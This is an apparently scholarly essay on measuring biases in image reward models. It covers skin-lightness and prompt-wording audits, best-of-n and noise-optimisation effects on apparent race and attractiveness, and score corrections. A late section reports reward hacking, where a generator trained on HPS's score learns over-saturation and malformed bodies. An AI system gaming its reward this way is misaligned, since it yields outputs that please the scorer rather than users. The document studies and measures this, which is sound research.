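ImageReward has one of the clearest rankings by apparent race but hardly responds to skin lightness. On photographs, Xu measured an asymmetry of +0.016 points between the lightest and darkest versions of a face, with a confidence interval from −0.005 to +0.038. Even at the upper end, the predicted chance that people prefer the lightest version is only 51%.

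The edit was large enough to notice, with the lightest and darkest versions 30 units of L* apart, or roughly 60° on the ITA scale. If skin lightness were the main reason for ImageReward's ranking by race, a change of this size should have had a visible effect.

The order of the groups is also evidence against lightness as the main reason. ImageReward and HPS put Asian people last, whereas a scorer that rewarded light skin would probably put Black people last, since their skin is darker on average than that of East Asian people. Both findings make sense if the scorers respond to other things that differ between the groups, such as hair, facial features or clothing. Xu similarly writes that his edit doesn't reproduce a change of apparent race, and that his results therefore neither confirm nor refute the rankings.

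The two kinds of test also measure different things. White people could rank first in most sets by only a few hundredths of a point, which would look negligible in an average such as Xu's asymmetry.

HPSv2's asymmetry on photographs was 0.0022. Mannering and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.018 for HPSv2.1 on generated faces before any optimisation, so the asymmetry is roughly 0.12 to 0.24 standard deviations. The gap between the highest and lowest scoring ethnic groups in the FLUX scenes was 0.55 for HPSv2.0. Lightness could explain some of a gap that size, but probably not most of it. Here its effect runs in the opposite direction, since HPSv2 slightly favoured lighter skin in Xu's photographs, while White people scored lowest in the FLUX scenes.

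Two edits of the same photographs could test this directly. One would change hair and facial features while keeping the skin's L* constant, and the other would change only the L*. Both would need placebo edits, and the first would also need a generative editor, which would introduce side effects.

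## Changing the prompt's wording, length or requested style

Researchers can also keep the image fixed and change the prompt, which avoids edit artifacts. But if an image's score rises by half a point when "a photo of a lighthouse" becomes "a photograph of a lighthouse", the increase may be meaningless.

### The prompt offset

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between images under the same prompt. Adding an amount c(p) that depends on the prompt but not on the image therefore leaves the loss unchanged:

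[r(A, p) + c(p)] − [r(B, p) + c(p)] = r(A, p) − r(B, p)

The amount c(p) is the prompt offset. It could be +5 for every prompt that mentions a dog and −3 for every prompt longer than ten words, and no number of votes could rule this out.

A model's architecture can limit the offset without removing it. PickScore multiplies a text vector t by an image vector v and a learned constant s. If v̄ is the average vector of a large set of images, the score splits into two parts:

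s × (t · v) = s × (t · v̄) + s × (t · (v − v̄))

The first part is the same for every image, so prompts whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the average image vector get higher scores with almost any image. The LAION predictor has no such offset because it doesn't take the prompt as input.

Scorers that aren't trained on votes can have offsets too. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SpectraReward, which gives a vision-language model the picture and averages the log-probabilities of the prompt's words. Some words are easy to predict from the words before them. After "a cup of", "tea" is likely even if the picture shows a horse. Running the model without the picture gives an estimate of how much of the score comes from the text alone, which could be subtracted. Huang and colleagues don't subtract it, because their training compares only images made for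 the same prompt.

### When the offset matters

Whether the offset cancels depends on what the scores are for.

| Use of the scores | Does the offset cancel? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several images for one prompt | Yes |
| Comparing two generators' averages on the same prompts | Yes |
| Comparing averages on two different sets of prompts | No |
| Keeping every image that scores above a fixed threshold | No |
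| Keeping the top 30% of images made for many prompts | No |
| Comparing one image's scores under two prompts | No |

Some training methods also depend on the absolute score. The fine-tuning method that Xu and colleagues developed alongside ImageReward passes the score through a function that is flat on one side of a cut-off, so an offset in the score can determine whether a picture affects the generator at all.

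An offset that training leaves undetermined isn't necessarily random. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models for written answers on 378 prompts with four answers each. They pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Those answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for randomly selected answers.

They then subtracted each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separate reference answers. This didn't change the ranking of the answers to any prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences, and two of these had the largest losses.

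Some prompts get better answers than others, so a prompt's average score reflects real quality as well as the offset. Subtracting the average removes both. The experiment therefore shows that the raw scores contained useful information about differences between prompts, even in models whose training didn't require it. Image reward models may or may not behave the same way. Until someone checks, a higher average score on one set of prompts than on another is weak evidence that its pictures are better.

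### Scoring every picture under every prompt

A crossed design removes the offset by scoring at least two pictures under at least two prompts. For example, the pictures could be a photograph and a watercolour of the same lighthouse.

| Picture | "a photograph of a lighthouse" | "a watercolour of a lighthouse" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 21.0 | 21.5 | +0.5 |
| Watercolour | 19.6 | 21.1 | +1.5 |
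| Watercolour minus photograph | −1.4 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

Someone who scored only the watercolour would find that asking for a watercolour raises its score by 1.5 points. But the photograph gains 0.5 points too, although it fits the new prompt worse. The effect of requesting the style is the difference between the two differences:

[r(watercolour, p₂) − r(photograph, p₂)] − [r(watercolour, p₁) − r(photograph, p₁)] = −0.4 − (−1.4) = +1.0

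where p₁ asks for a photograph and p₂ for a watercolour. Adding any number to a whole column leaves the result unchanged, so the prompt offset cancels. Adding any number to a whole row leaves it unchanged too. If the watercolour loses points under every prompt because its colours are pale, that loss cancels as well.

A scorer can have a positive difference of differences and still give the wrong picture the higher score. Here, the watercolour scores lower than the photograph even when the prompt requests a watercolour. It is 0.9 points behind on average over the two prompts, and the matching prompt narrows that gap by only 0.5, which is half the difference of differences. The scorer would rank the pictures correctly under both prompts only if that half were larger than the average gap. A study should therefore report the gap under each prompt and the difference between them.

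The calculation also assumes that the effects add up on the scale of the score. VQAScore is a probability, so it can't exceed 100%. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 90% only to 96%. Two pictures whose scores change equally in log-odds would therefore seem to change by different amounts. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first avoids this.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested a reward model for written answers using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male, where this shouldn't affect the answer. A language model answered each prompt 16 times, and the reward model scored each answer under both prompts in the pair. The analysis included only answers without words that would have to change with the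 person's race or gender.

| What the prompt pair varied | Gain under the white or male prompt, answers written for that prompt | Same gain, answers written for the black or female prompt | Constant part | Bonus for the answer's own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.33 | +0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | +0.38 | +0.09 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The constant part is the average of the two gains, and the bonus is half of their difference. The constant part raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect which answer wins and shouldn't be read as a bias in favour of white people and men. The bonus does affect the result, because the reward model gives higher scores to answers written for the group in the prompt, even though the group should make no difference.

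### Four ways a longer prompt can change the score

The prompt offset is one reason a score may change when a prompt gets longer. The scorer may also cut off the end of the prompt, make little use of the later words, or correctly detect that the picture doesn't show everything the longer prompt describes.

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two mark the beginning and end, leaving 75 for the prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 inherit this limit from CLIP. ImageReward's published code appears to cut prompts off at 35 tokens. HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, which accepts far longer texts, so ordinary prompts should fit unless the scoring code sets its own limit.

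Measuring a scorer's prompt length limit is safer than relying on the documentation. A researcher can change the last word of longer and longer prompts while keeping the picture the same. Once that word lies beyond the limit, the scorer receives identical inputs and the score stays exactly the same.

Generators such as SDXL and FLUX.1 also limit prompt length, so *RePrompt* (2025), which trains a language model to rewrite prompts, rewards rewrites of 15 to 77 tokens. If the limit cuts off the words "with a wooden pier", the picture will probably have no pier, and a scorer that processes the whole prompt would correctly give it a lower score.

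Even words within the limit can have little effect if they come late. CLIP learned from web captions, which are usually short, so few of its training examples depended on the fiftieth word. In SpectraReward, single words have less effect in longer prompts because the score is an average over all the words. If one wrong detail lowers a word's log-probability by 4, the average drops by 0.5 in an eight-word prompt but by only 0.1 in a 40-word prompt. Huang and colleagues mention this dilution as a concern. It doesn't change the ranking of images for one prompt, because every image's total is divided by the same number. But it shrinks the gaps between their scores, which matters when a developer adds the score to other rewards.

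A picture is also more likely to contain an error when the prompt has more details. If a generator gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it produces a completely correct picture 81% of the time for a prompt with two details, but only 35% of the time for a prompt with ten. How much an error lowers the score depends on the scorer. A judge that averages the answers to yes/no questions takes off 20 percentage points for one error in five questions, but only about three for one error in 30. If pictures for more detailed prompts score lower for these reasons, the difference isn't a bias.

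### Prompts that tell the causes apart

Suppose a picture shows a red balloon over a beach with a wooden pier. The following versions of the prompt separate some of the causes.

| Version | Prompt | What changes compared with the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | "a red balloon over a beach" | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | "a beach with a red balloon above it" | The wording |
| Neutral padding | "an image in which one can see a red balloon over a beach" | The length, but not the content |
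| True detail | "a red balloon over a beach with a wooden pier" | The length, plus a detail the picture shows |
| False detail | "a red balloon over a beach with a stone tower" | The length, plus a detail the picture doesn't show |
| Quality tags | "a red balloon over a beach, highly detailed, 8k" | The length, plus words meant to improve the picture |

Comparing the true detail with the false one keeps the length the same, but the words "pier" and "tower" may have different offsets. To cancel the offsets, an inpainting model can replace the pier with a tower in a second picture, so that each detail is true of one picture and false of the other. Subtracting the pier-minus-tower score difference for the second picture from that for the first then measures how strongly the scorer responds to the detail.

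Moving the detail further back in the prompt, by adding neutral padding before it, then separates two of the remaining causes. If the response falls, say from 1.2 points at the beginning to 0.9 after 20 words and 0.4 after 40, the scorer makes less use of later words. If the response is exactly zero after 90 words, the detail was cut off.

Another test adds neutral padding to the prompt and scores two pictures, one that fits the prompt and one that doesn't. If padding lowers both scores by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. If the gap between the scores shrinks, long prompts make the scorer worse at telling good matches from bad ones.

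Paraphrasing the prompt serves as a control, because the gap between two pictures' scores should stay roughly the same under every paraphrase. How much the gap varies indicates how large another effect has to be to deserve attention. *Poolwise* rescores answers under three paraphrases of their prompt, and also under a generic instruction and under other answers' prompts.

A paraphrase has to preserve the meaning, and a person should check that it does. "Grass eating a horse" has the same words and length as "a horse eating grass" but describes a different picture. If a word from the prompt appears as text in the picture, the paraphrase should keep that word, or the test will also measure the scorer's response to visible text.

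Xu and colleagues used a classifier to find quality tags in the prompts of ImageReward's training set. People's average ratings of the resulting pictures for fit, fidelity and overall satisfaction generally rose with the share of quality tags in the prompt. The tags may have made the generator draw better pictures, or people who use them may also write better prompts.

ImageReward was trained on rankings of pictures made for the same prompt, so its training loss never compared pictures whose prompts had different tags. If adding "8k" to the prompt raises the score of an unchanged picture, the increase is therefore not a learned estimate of how much people like pictures made with such prompts. The tag could still change the gap between the scores of a sharp picture and a blurred one. The crossed design would reveal this by scoring both pictures with and without the tag.

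### Richer pictures with lower scores

Users often have a language model expand a short prompt before they generate a picture. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that the resulting pictures are richer but get lower scores, which they call a scoring paradox. They took 800 base prompts from DiffusionDB and a collection of photo captions, refined them with language models, and generated pictures from both versions with six generators. The table gives the average change in score from the base pictures to the refined ones.

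| Generator | CLIP × 100 | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 × 100 | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −2.7 | −0.27 | −0.29 | −0.3 | +0.29 |
| SDXL | −2.9 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.1 | +0.41 |
| SD3.5-Turbo | −1.4 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.1 | +0.23 |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | −2.2 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.1 | +0.30 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −1.4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.1 | +0.25 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.7 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.1 | +0.20 |

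All four scorers that use the prompt gave the refined pictures lower average scores for every generator, while an aesthetic predictor that doesn't use the prompt gave them higher ones. Most of the decreases are small, though. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore's average gap corresponds to a predicted 57% chance that people prefer the base picture. For the five newer generators, the chance is between 50.5% and 53%. ImageReward's gaps are similar, and so are HPSv2's if its multiplier is near 100.

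To interpret these results, we need to know which prompt the scorers received with the refined pictures. Ba and colleagues write that current reward models undervalue complex images "paired with simple prompts", and they explain the paradox by comparing pictures "for the same prompt". This suggests that they scored both pictures under the base prompt, which would cancel the offset. But they don't specify which prompt they used for the table. If they scored each refined picture under its own refined prompt, the decrease could come from the offset, a cut-off prompt or the larger number of details.

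Their explanation is that CLIP's score drops when a picture contains a lot that the prompt doesn't mention. They express it with an approximate formula:

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A simple picture contains 16 units, 8 of which it shares with the prompt, so its score is 8 / √160 = 0.63. A richer picture contains 36 units and shares 9, so its score is 9 / √360 = 0.47, although it shows more of what the user asked for. The formula illustrates the idea, but CLIP's cosine isn't measured in units of information, and the formula doesn't cover ImageReward, which combines text and image differently.

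The refined pictures may also fit the base prompts slightly worse. Experts checked 1,000 examples from a larger collection that the team made by the same kind of refinement, and 95% of the pictures met the requirements. If the other 5% lost an average of 0.44 PickScore points, they alone would account for the 0.022-point decrease with SD3.5-Turbo.

Another result in the same study makes it less likely that the reward models penalize rich pictures in general. PickScore scored the refined picture higher than the winning picture from Pick-a-Pic in 75% of comparisons, and HPSv2 did so in 72%. However, the refined pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the winning pictures came from the generators in Pick-a-Pic, so richness isn't the only difference.

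Ba and colleagues trained a new scorer, ICT, not to subtract points for extra detail once a picture shows everything in the prompt. ICT gave the refined pictures higher average scores for five of the six generators. These scores are weak evidence that people would prefer the refined pictures, because the training labels gave every refined picture a perfect score. ICT also preferred the refined picture in 100% of the comparisons with pictures from Pick-a-Pic, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the generator.

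A cleaner test would start with a base picture and add details that the prompt neither mentions nor rules out, such as a patterned curtain behind a cat. The researcher would score both versions under the short prompt and under one that mentions the curtain, and ask people which picture they prefer under each. If the reward model scored the picture with the curtain lower under the short prompt, even though people preferred it, the model would have the bias that Ba and colleagues describe.

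### Deliberately unattractive pictures

Style requests are a harder test when most voters dislike the requested style. Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 300 captions of everyday scenes to request two to four normally undesirable properties, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a lack of detail. Image generators then produced one picture from each original prompt and one from its rewritten version.

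The team scored both pictures under both prompts, as in a crossed design. A vision-language model decided which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better, and its decisions agreed well with human ratings. The table gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which each scorer picked the same picture under the rewritten prompt.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
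| BLIP | No | 97% |
| CLIP | No | 91% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% |
| HPS, first version | Yes | 84% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| MPS | Yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. In one example, it scored two pictures against the same prompt and gave 11.89 to the one made for that prompt and 14.56 to the ordinary one.

Long prompts are unlikely to explain why the reward models were less accurate than the models they were built on. The rewritten prompts were longer than the captions, but PickScore and HPSv2.1 have the same prompt length limit as CLIP, and ImageReward is built on BLIP. The lower accuracy therefore probably comes from preference training. HPSv3 can't be compared this way because Guo and colleagues didn't test its base model, Qwen2-VL, without preference training.

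The high accuracy of CLIP and BLIP might only reflect a general preference for unattractive pictures. For most of the scorers, the published accuracy and F1 score (another measure of correct choices) imply that the unattractive picture was almost always the right answer, so a scorer that always favoured unattractive pictures would have done very well. To rule this out, we would need to know how often CLIP and BLIP chose the attractive picture under the ordinary prompt, which the published tables don't include.

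They do include average gaps under the ordinary prompt for HPSv2, HPSv3 and ImageReward, and all three gave higher average scores to the ordinary pictures for each of the ten generators. ImageReward's 76% under the rewritten prompt therefore suggests that it does respond to the request. HPSv3 may respond as well, but too weakly to outweigh its general tendency to score polished pictures higher, like the scorer in the lighthouse example. Publishing the average scores for all four combinations of picture and prompt would show whether it does.

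The developers trained these models to predict what people generally like, so Guo and colleagues don't regard the result as a technical failure. They object to that goal, because a user who asks for an ugly picture should get one. They also note that HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs where annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence, which would leave out many pairs that reveal unusual tastes.

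### Changing only the emotion

The two pictures in each of these pairs came from different prompts, so they could differ in content as well as style. In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and used an image editor to make the same people angry, fearful or sad. They then scored both versions under a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Correct choices, anger | Correct choices, fear | Correct choices, sadness |
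|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 usually scored the happy face higher, even when the prompt described an angry one. But the happy picture was always the unedited one, so edit artifacts may explain part of the difference. Editing sad or angry faces to look happy would show how large that part is. If the happy faces still scored higher by a similar margin, artifacts couldn't be the main cause.

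The same approach would work for artistic styles. An editor could turn one photograph into a watercolour and process another photograph of the same scene with an instruction to preserve its style. Scoring both results under a photograph prompt and a watercolour prompt would cancel the prompt offset and any edit artifact whose effect is the same under both prompts.

### Photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues also tested 2,928 photographs with intentional blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption that mentioned the effect and one that left it out. The generator Z-Image Turbo then made a clean picture from the second caption. When HPSv3 scored both images against the caption that requested the effect, it gave the clean picture 5.90 points more on average than the original photograph, although its scores usually range only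 from about 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated worn or faulty film, the gap was 13.2 points.

Both pictures had the same caption, so the offset cancels. But one was a photograph and the other was generated, and they may have differed in composition and many other details. Adding blur or grain directly to the clean picture would avoid this problem. Scoring both versions under both captions would then show how much the request changes the gap.

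HPSv3 gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, which would put them tenth out of 12 on its leaderboard of image generators. The offset doesn't cancel in this comparison, because each painting was scored with a caption written for it, while the generators made their images from the leaderboard's own prompts.

Guo and colleagues checked that BLIP could match the paintings with their captions. BLIP gave correct pairs an average score of 0.996 and shuffled pairs 0.086, so bad captions are an unlikely explanation. This check doesn't measure HPSv3's offset for these captions. Measuring it would require the generators on the leaderboard to generate images from the paintings' captions, so that HPSv3 could score each painting and its generated counterparts with the same caption.

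## From a score difference to the images that selection and optimisation produce

Developers mostly use scores to pick the best of several images or to optimise a generator to produce higher-scoring ones. How much this changes a factor in the resulting images depends on how the score responds to edits, which images are available, and how strong the optimisation is.

### The arithmetic of best-of-n selection

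Suppose that among the candidate images for one prompt, the score and the factor follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages,

factor = ρ × score + remainder

where the remainder averages zero and is independent of the score. Best-of-n selection uses only the score, so the remainder still averages zero in the selected images, and

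expected shift in the factor = ρ × m(n) standard deviations

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values, about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64.

An edit doesn't measure ρ directly. It measures b, the number of points that the score gains per unit of the factor. If nothing else that affects the score varies with the factor in the pool of candidates, then

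ρ = b × σ(factor) / σ(score)

where σ is the standard deviation in the pool. Take an invented pool of harbour pictures with an average chroma of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Edits show that the scorer adds 0.02 points per unit of chroma, and the scores in the pool have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then ρ = 0.02 × 10 / 0.5 = 0.4. Choosing the best of four raises the average chroma by 0.4 × 1.03 × 10 = 4.1 units, and choosing the best of 16 raises it by 7.1.

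The same arithmetic applies approximately to two groups. In the FLUX scenes that Cai and colleagues tested, HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, ρ is half that gap, or 0.30. The highest-scoring of four images would show a man about 65% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 about 76%.

### Why the pool matters as much as the scorer

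The four invented pools of harbour pictures below all have an average chroma of 40. The scores within each pool have a standard deviation of 0.5, except in the pool with similar colours.

| Pool | Points per unit of chroma, from edits | Standard deviation of chroma | Other differences in the more colourful pictures | Shift in chroma, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied colours | 0.02 | 10 | None | +4.1 |
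| Similar colours | 0.02 | 5 | None | +1.1 |
| Colourful and well composed | 0 | 10 | Better composition, worth 0.02 points per unit of chroma | +4.1 |
| Colourful but badly composed | 0.02 | 10 | Worse composition, costing 0.02 points per unit of chroma | 0 |

Halving the spread of colours cuts the shift to about a quarter, because the pictures vary less in colour and colour decides fewer of the contests. In the pool where colourful pictures also tend to be well composed, selection makes the results more colourful even though the scorer ignores colour. Editing only the colour of a picture would correctly show that this scorer has no colour bias, but it would not predict that increase.

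If the response is curved, the same scorer can also shift one generator's output and not another's, depending on where the candidates' values lie. The invented scorer from the discussion of generated faces, for example, scores skin highest at L* = 55. If the candidates' skin ranges evenly from 50 to 60, the selected images will be close to 55 and the average won't change. If it ranges from 65 to 75, the darkest candidate always scores highest, so selection darkens the output.

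### Skin tone after choosing the best of four

Xu measured such shifts with ITA, the skin-tone angle, which is higher for lighter skin. He selected the highest-scoring of four candidates and subtracted the shift from picking one of the four at random. Subtracting this baseline removes any shift caused by an unbalanced pool, and the baseline should be near zero if the pool is balanced.

The table gives his results in degrees and in units of L*, converted at the rates he measured when he edited the skin (3.35° per unit on generated faces and 2.05° on photographs).

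| Scorer | Generated faces | Photographs | Generated faces, in L* | Photographs, in L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° | −7.8 | +0.1 |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° | −4.3 | +2.1 |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| ImageReward | −0.2° | −1.3° | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The confidence intervals exclude zero for HPSv2 and PickScore on both generated and photographed faces, and for the LAION predictor on generated faces only. Selection with HPSv2 darkened generated faces and lightened photographed ones. Xu describes PickScore's shift as 1.6 times smaller on photographs, but the difference disappears when the shift is measured in L*, so it may only reflect how the angle responds to lightness on the two sets.

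He doesn't explain how he drew the four candidates. The obvious way is to draw them from the seven edited versions of one face, which would give confidence intervals about as wide as his. In that case, always picking the darkest of the four would give an average shift of −12 units of L*, or about −40° on generated faces. The LAION predictor's −26.1° would be roughly two thirds of the largest possible shift.

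Such a pool would also explain how HPSv2's small score differences led to a large shift. Seven versions of one face have the same pose, background and expression, so even a tiny response to skin lightness can determine which one scores highest. A real generator's candidates differ in all of these ways. Suppose that for one prompt, the standard deviation was 5 units for skin lightness and 0.3 points for the LAION predictor's score. On generated faces, the predictor's asymmetry of −0.211 over 30 units of L* is about −0.007 points per unit. The formula then gives a shift of −0.6 units, or about −2° instead of −26°.

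If the candidates are versions of one face, the best-of-four results aren't an independent check on the response curves, because both come from the same scores. An independent check would be to generate, say, 16 unedited images for each of many prompts and compare the shift after selection with the shift predicted from the edits.

### From selection to optimisation

Selection can only choose among images that already exist. ReNO, the noise-optimisation method by Eyring and colleagues, changes the image step by step. It generates an image from random noise, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score fastest, makes that change and repeats:

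new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × score]

The gradient is the direction of fastest increase, λ sets the weight of the score, and the term K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. ReNO uses generators that need only one denoising step, because gradients tend to become unstable when they pass through many steps. It also combines several reward models and takes at most about 50 optimisation steps, so that the search is less likely to find images that exploit the flaws of any one model.

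Abdel Magid and colleagues ran ReNO for 100 steps with one scorer at a time. This shows the effect of each scorer on its own, but it optimises more aggressively than ReNO's developers advise.

They wanted to know whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention race. Image generators often produce the same kind of person for a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", so they first had to find noise that produced other people. They made reference images for 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation. For each combination, they searched for noise that gave a similar person under the neutral prompt, then started ReNO from that noise.

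To assign people to groups, the researchers started with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They used CLIP to turn the portraits into vectors, averaged the vectors for each of eight groups, and gave every generated image the label of the closest average. The table shows how many images that started with a non-White label ended with a White one, averaged over three generators.

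| Scorer used for optimisation | Non-White images classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Nearly all the images that initially showed White people continued to do so. HPS and ImageReward are also the two scorers that ranked White people highest in the matched sets, so the direction of the shift agrees with the score gaps there.

The researchers had searched for starting noise that made the generator depart from its usual output, so almost any change to the noise might bring that output back. But when they ran the optimisation in reverse, lowering the score instead of raising it, far more of the images kept their original group. Disturbing the noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the changes in group. The differences between scorers are harder to interpret, because the runs gave HPS a weight of 5 and CLIP a weight of 0.01,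 and the two scores have different units.

The CLIP-based labels are another weak point. HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP model, so optimising its score could shift an image's CLIP vector towards the "White" average without changing the person's appearance as much. This is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because ImageReward is built on BLIP and still reached 76.1%. But CLIP also guided the search for the starting noise, and some of those images may have matched their group better in CLIP's vectors than they would in a person's judgement. Having people label a sample of images before and after optimisation would show how large the change in appearance is.

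In a separate test with prompts that named the person's gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues used an automatic classifier to count sexualised images. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. None of the edited pairs in the audits changed how much clothing people wore, so nobody could have predicted this increase from those pairs.

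### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They generated 5,000 images with each of three generators, using 20 optimisation steps, and had a neural network rate the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo, which had initially followed the prompt less well. SD-Turbo's faces also became more attractive. The HPSv2.1 scores rose for all three generators, although the faces now fitted the prompt worse. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that HPSv2.1 often scores the ordinary picture higher when the prompt asks for an unattractive one.

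In a smaller run of 50 steps with PixArt-α, they compared this prompt with "a photo of a face" and "a photo of an attractive face". Attractiveness rose with all three. Among the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Almost all the faces that changed age group became younger. A classifier labelled every face as white before and after optimisation, so this test had no racial diversity for the optimisation to remove. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that HPSv2.1 has no effect on apparent race.

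Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so it affects every later image. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 using HPSv2.1's scores, and a smaller, faces-only model using PickScore's. Over three rounds of training, attractiveness tended to rise in both models, and the faces became younger and more often female. In the face model, which had started with more racial variety, non-white faces often became white. The ratings also became less varied, though partly because many were already close to the maximum of 1.

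These results are less independent of each other than they seem. The network learned attractiveness mainly from labelled photographs of celebrities, and the celebrities labelled attractive are probably younger and more often women. If optimisation makes faces younger and more feminine, the network may rate them as more attractive for that reason alone. It might also respond to sharper or better-lit pictures, and Mannering and colleagues note that fine-tuning removed visible flaws. Optimising the same starting images for sharpness alone would show how much of the rise in attractiveness ratings comes from better image quality.

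### Where no edited pair has been

The best-of-n formula has a close equivalent for noise optimisation. If the score and the factor both depended linearly on the noise, raising the score by k standard deviations would shift the factor by ρ × k standard deviations. Optimisation would then have the same effect as selecting from a much larger pool.

Optimisation raised PixArt-α's average score under the "unattractive" prompt from 0.284 to 0.348. The standard deviation before optimisation was 0.009, so the increase was about seven standard deviations. Choosing the best of 64 images gives an increase of 2.3 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, only about one random image in 780 billion would score seven standard deviations above the average.

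In ordinary generated faces, Mannering and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 to 0.29 between HPSv2.1's score and predicted attractiveness. With a standard deviation of 0.14 for attractiveness, the linear formula predicts that attractiveness would rise by 0.1 to 0.3, but it rose by 0.72. The comparison is rough because the correlations come from other generators and prompts, but it suggests that the relation isn't linear over a change this large. ReNO recalculates the gradient after every step, so it can move through images in which attractiveness raises the score more than it does in ordinary ones.

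The term K does little to prevent this because it only controls the length of the noise vector. For a picture 512 pixels wide, the noise typically consists of 16,384 numbers, and the vector has a length of about 128. Moving seven units in a direction unrelated to the original noise increases the length only to about 128.2. The new vector has an ordinary length but points in a direction that random sampling would almost never produce.

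Changing skin lightness by 15 units, or chroma by 40%, tests how the scorer responds to one property in images that are still close to ordinary pictures. Optimisation can change thousands of properties at once, including ones that nobody thought of editing. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPS's score as the reward. The score rose, and the pictures became over-saturated. A chroma sweep might have predicted the over-saturation, but the generator also drew duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

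The researchers then collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with such structural errors and one without. HPS scored the picture without errors higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward did so in 133, with seven ties, and the aesthetic predictor in only 84. The pictures in each pair also differed in other ways, because neither was an edited version of the other. Still, if an extra arm barely changes a score, optimising for that score does little to prevent extra arms. The errors also appeared when Hong and colleagues trained on an object detector's score instead of HPS's, so they aren't specific to models of human preference.

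### Correcting the score

Once researchers have measured a bias, they can try to subtract it. Mannering and colleagues use

corrected score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

where S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness. They choose β₀ and β₁ to keep two things small: the change to the scores, and the mutual information between A and the corrected score. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Only β₀ affects which image wins, since β₁ adds the same amount to every score.

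They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000. Lowering the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 on Stable Diffusion v3.5's faces requires subtracting about a quarter of a standard deviation from the score for each standard deviation of attractiveness. By the best-of-n formula, the best of 16 images would then be 0.16 standard deviations more attractive than average, instead of 0.58. This assumes the correlation is the same among images for a single prompt as it is across the 9,000 test images. Those images came from many prompts, so the prompt offset may account for some of the correlation.

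A lower correlation between score and predicted attractiveness is weak evidence that the correction works, because the researchers fitted the correction to remove that relation. Here are three invented scorers whose scores all rise by one point per unit of predicted attractiveness in the pool. The correction subtracts one point per unit, and the edit raises attractiveness by one unit.

| Cause of the relation in the pool | Effect of the edit before correction | Effect of the edit after correction |
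|---|---|---|
| The scorer rewards attractive faces | +1.0 | 0 |
| The scorer rewards good lighting, which attractive faces tend to have | 0 | −1.0 |
| The scorer rewards attractive faces, but these fit their prompts slightly worse | +1.6 | +0.6 |

The correction brings the correlation to zero in all three cases. But the scorer that rewards lighting starts to penalise attractive faces, and the scorer whose attractive faces fit their prompts less well keeps more than a third of its bias.

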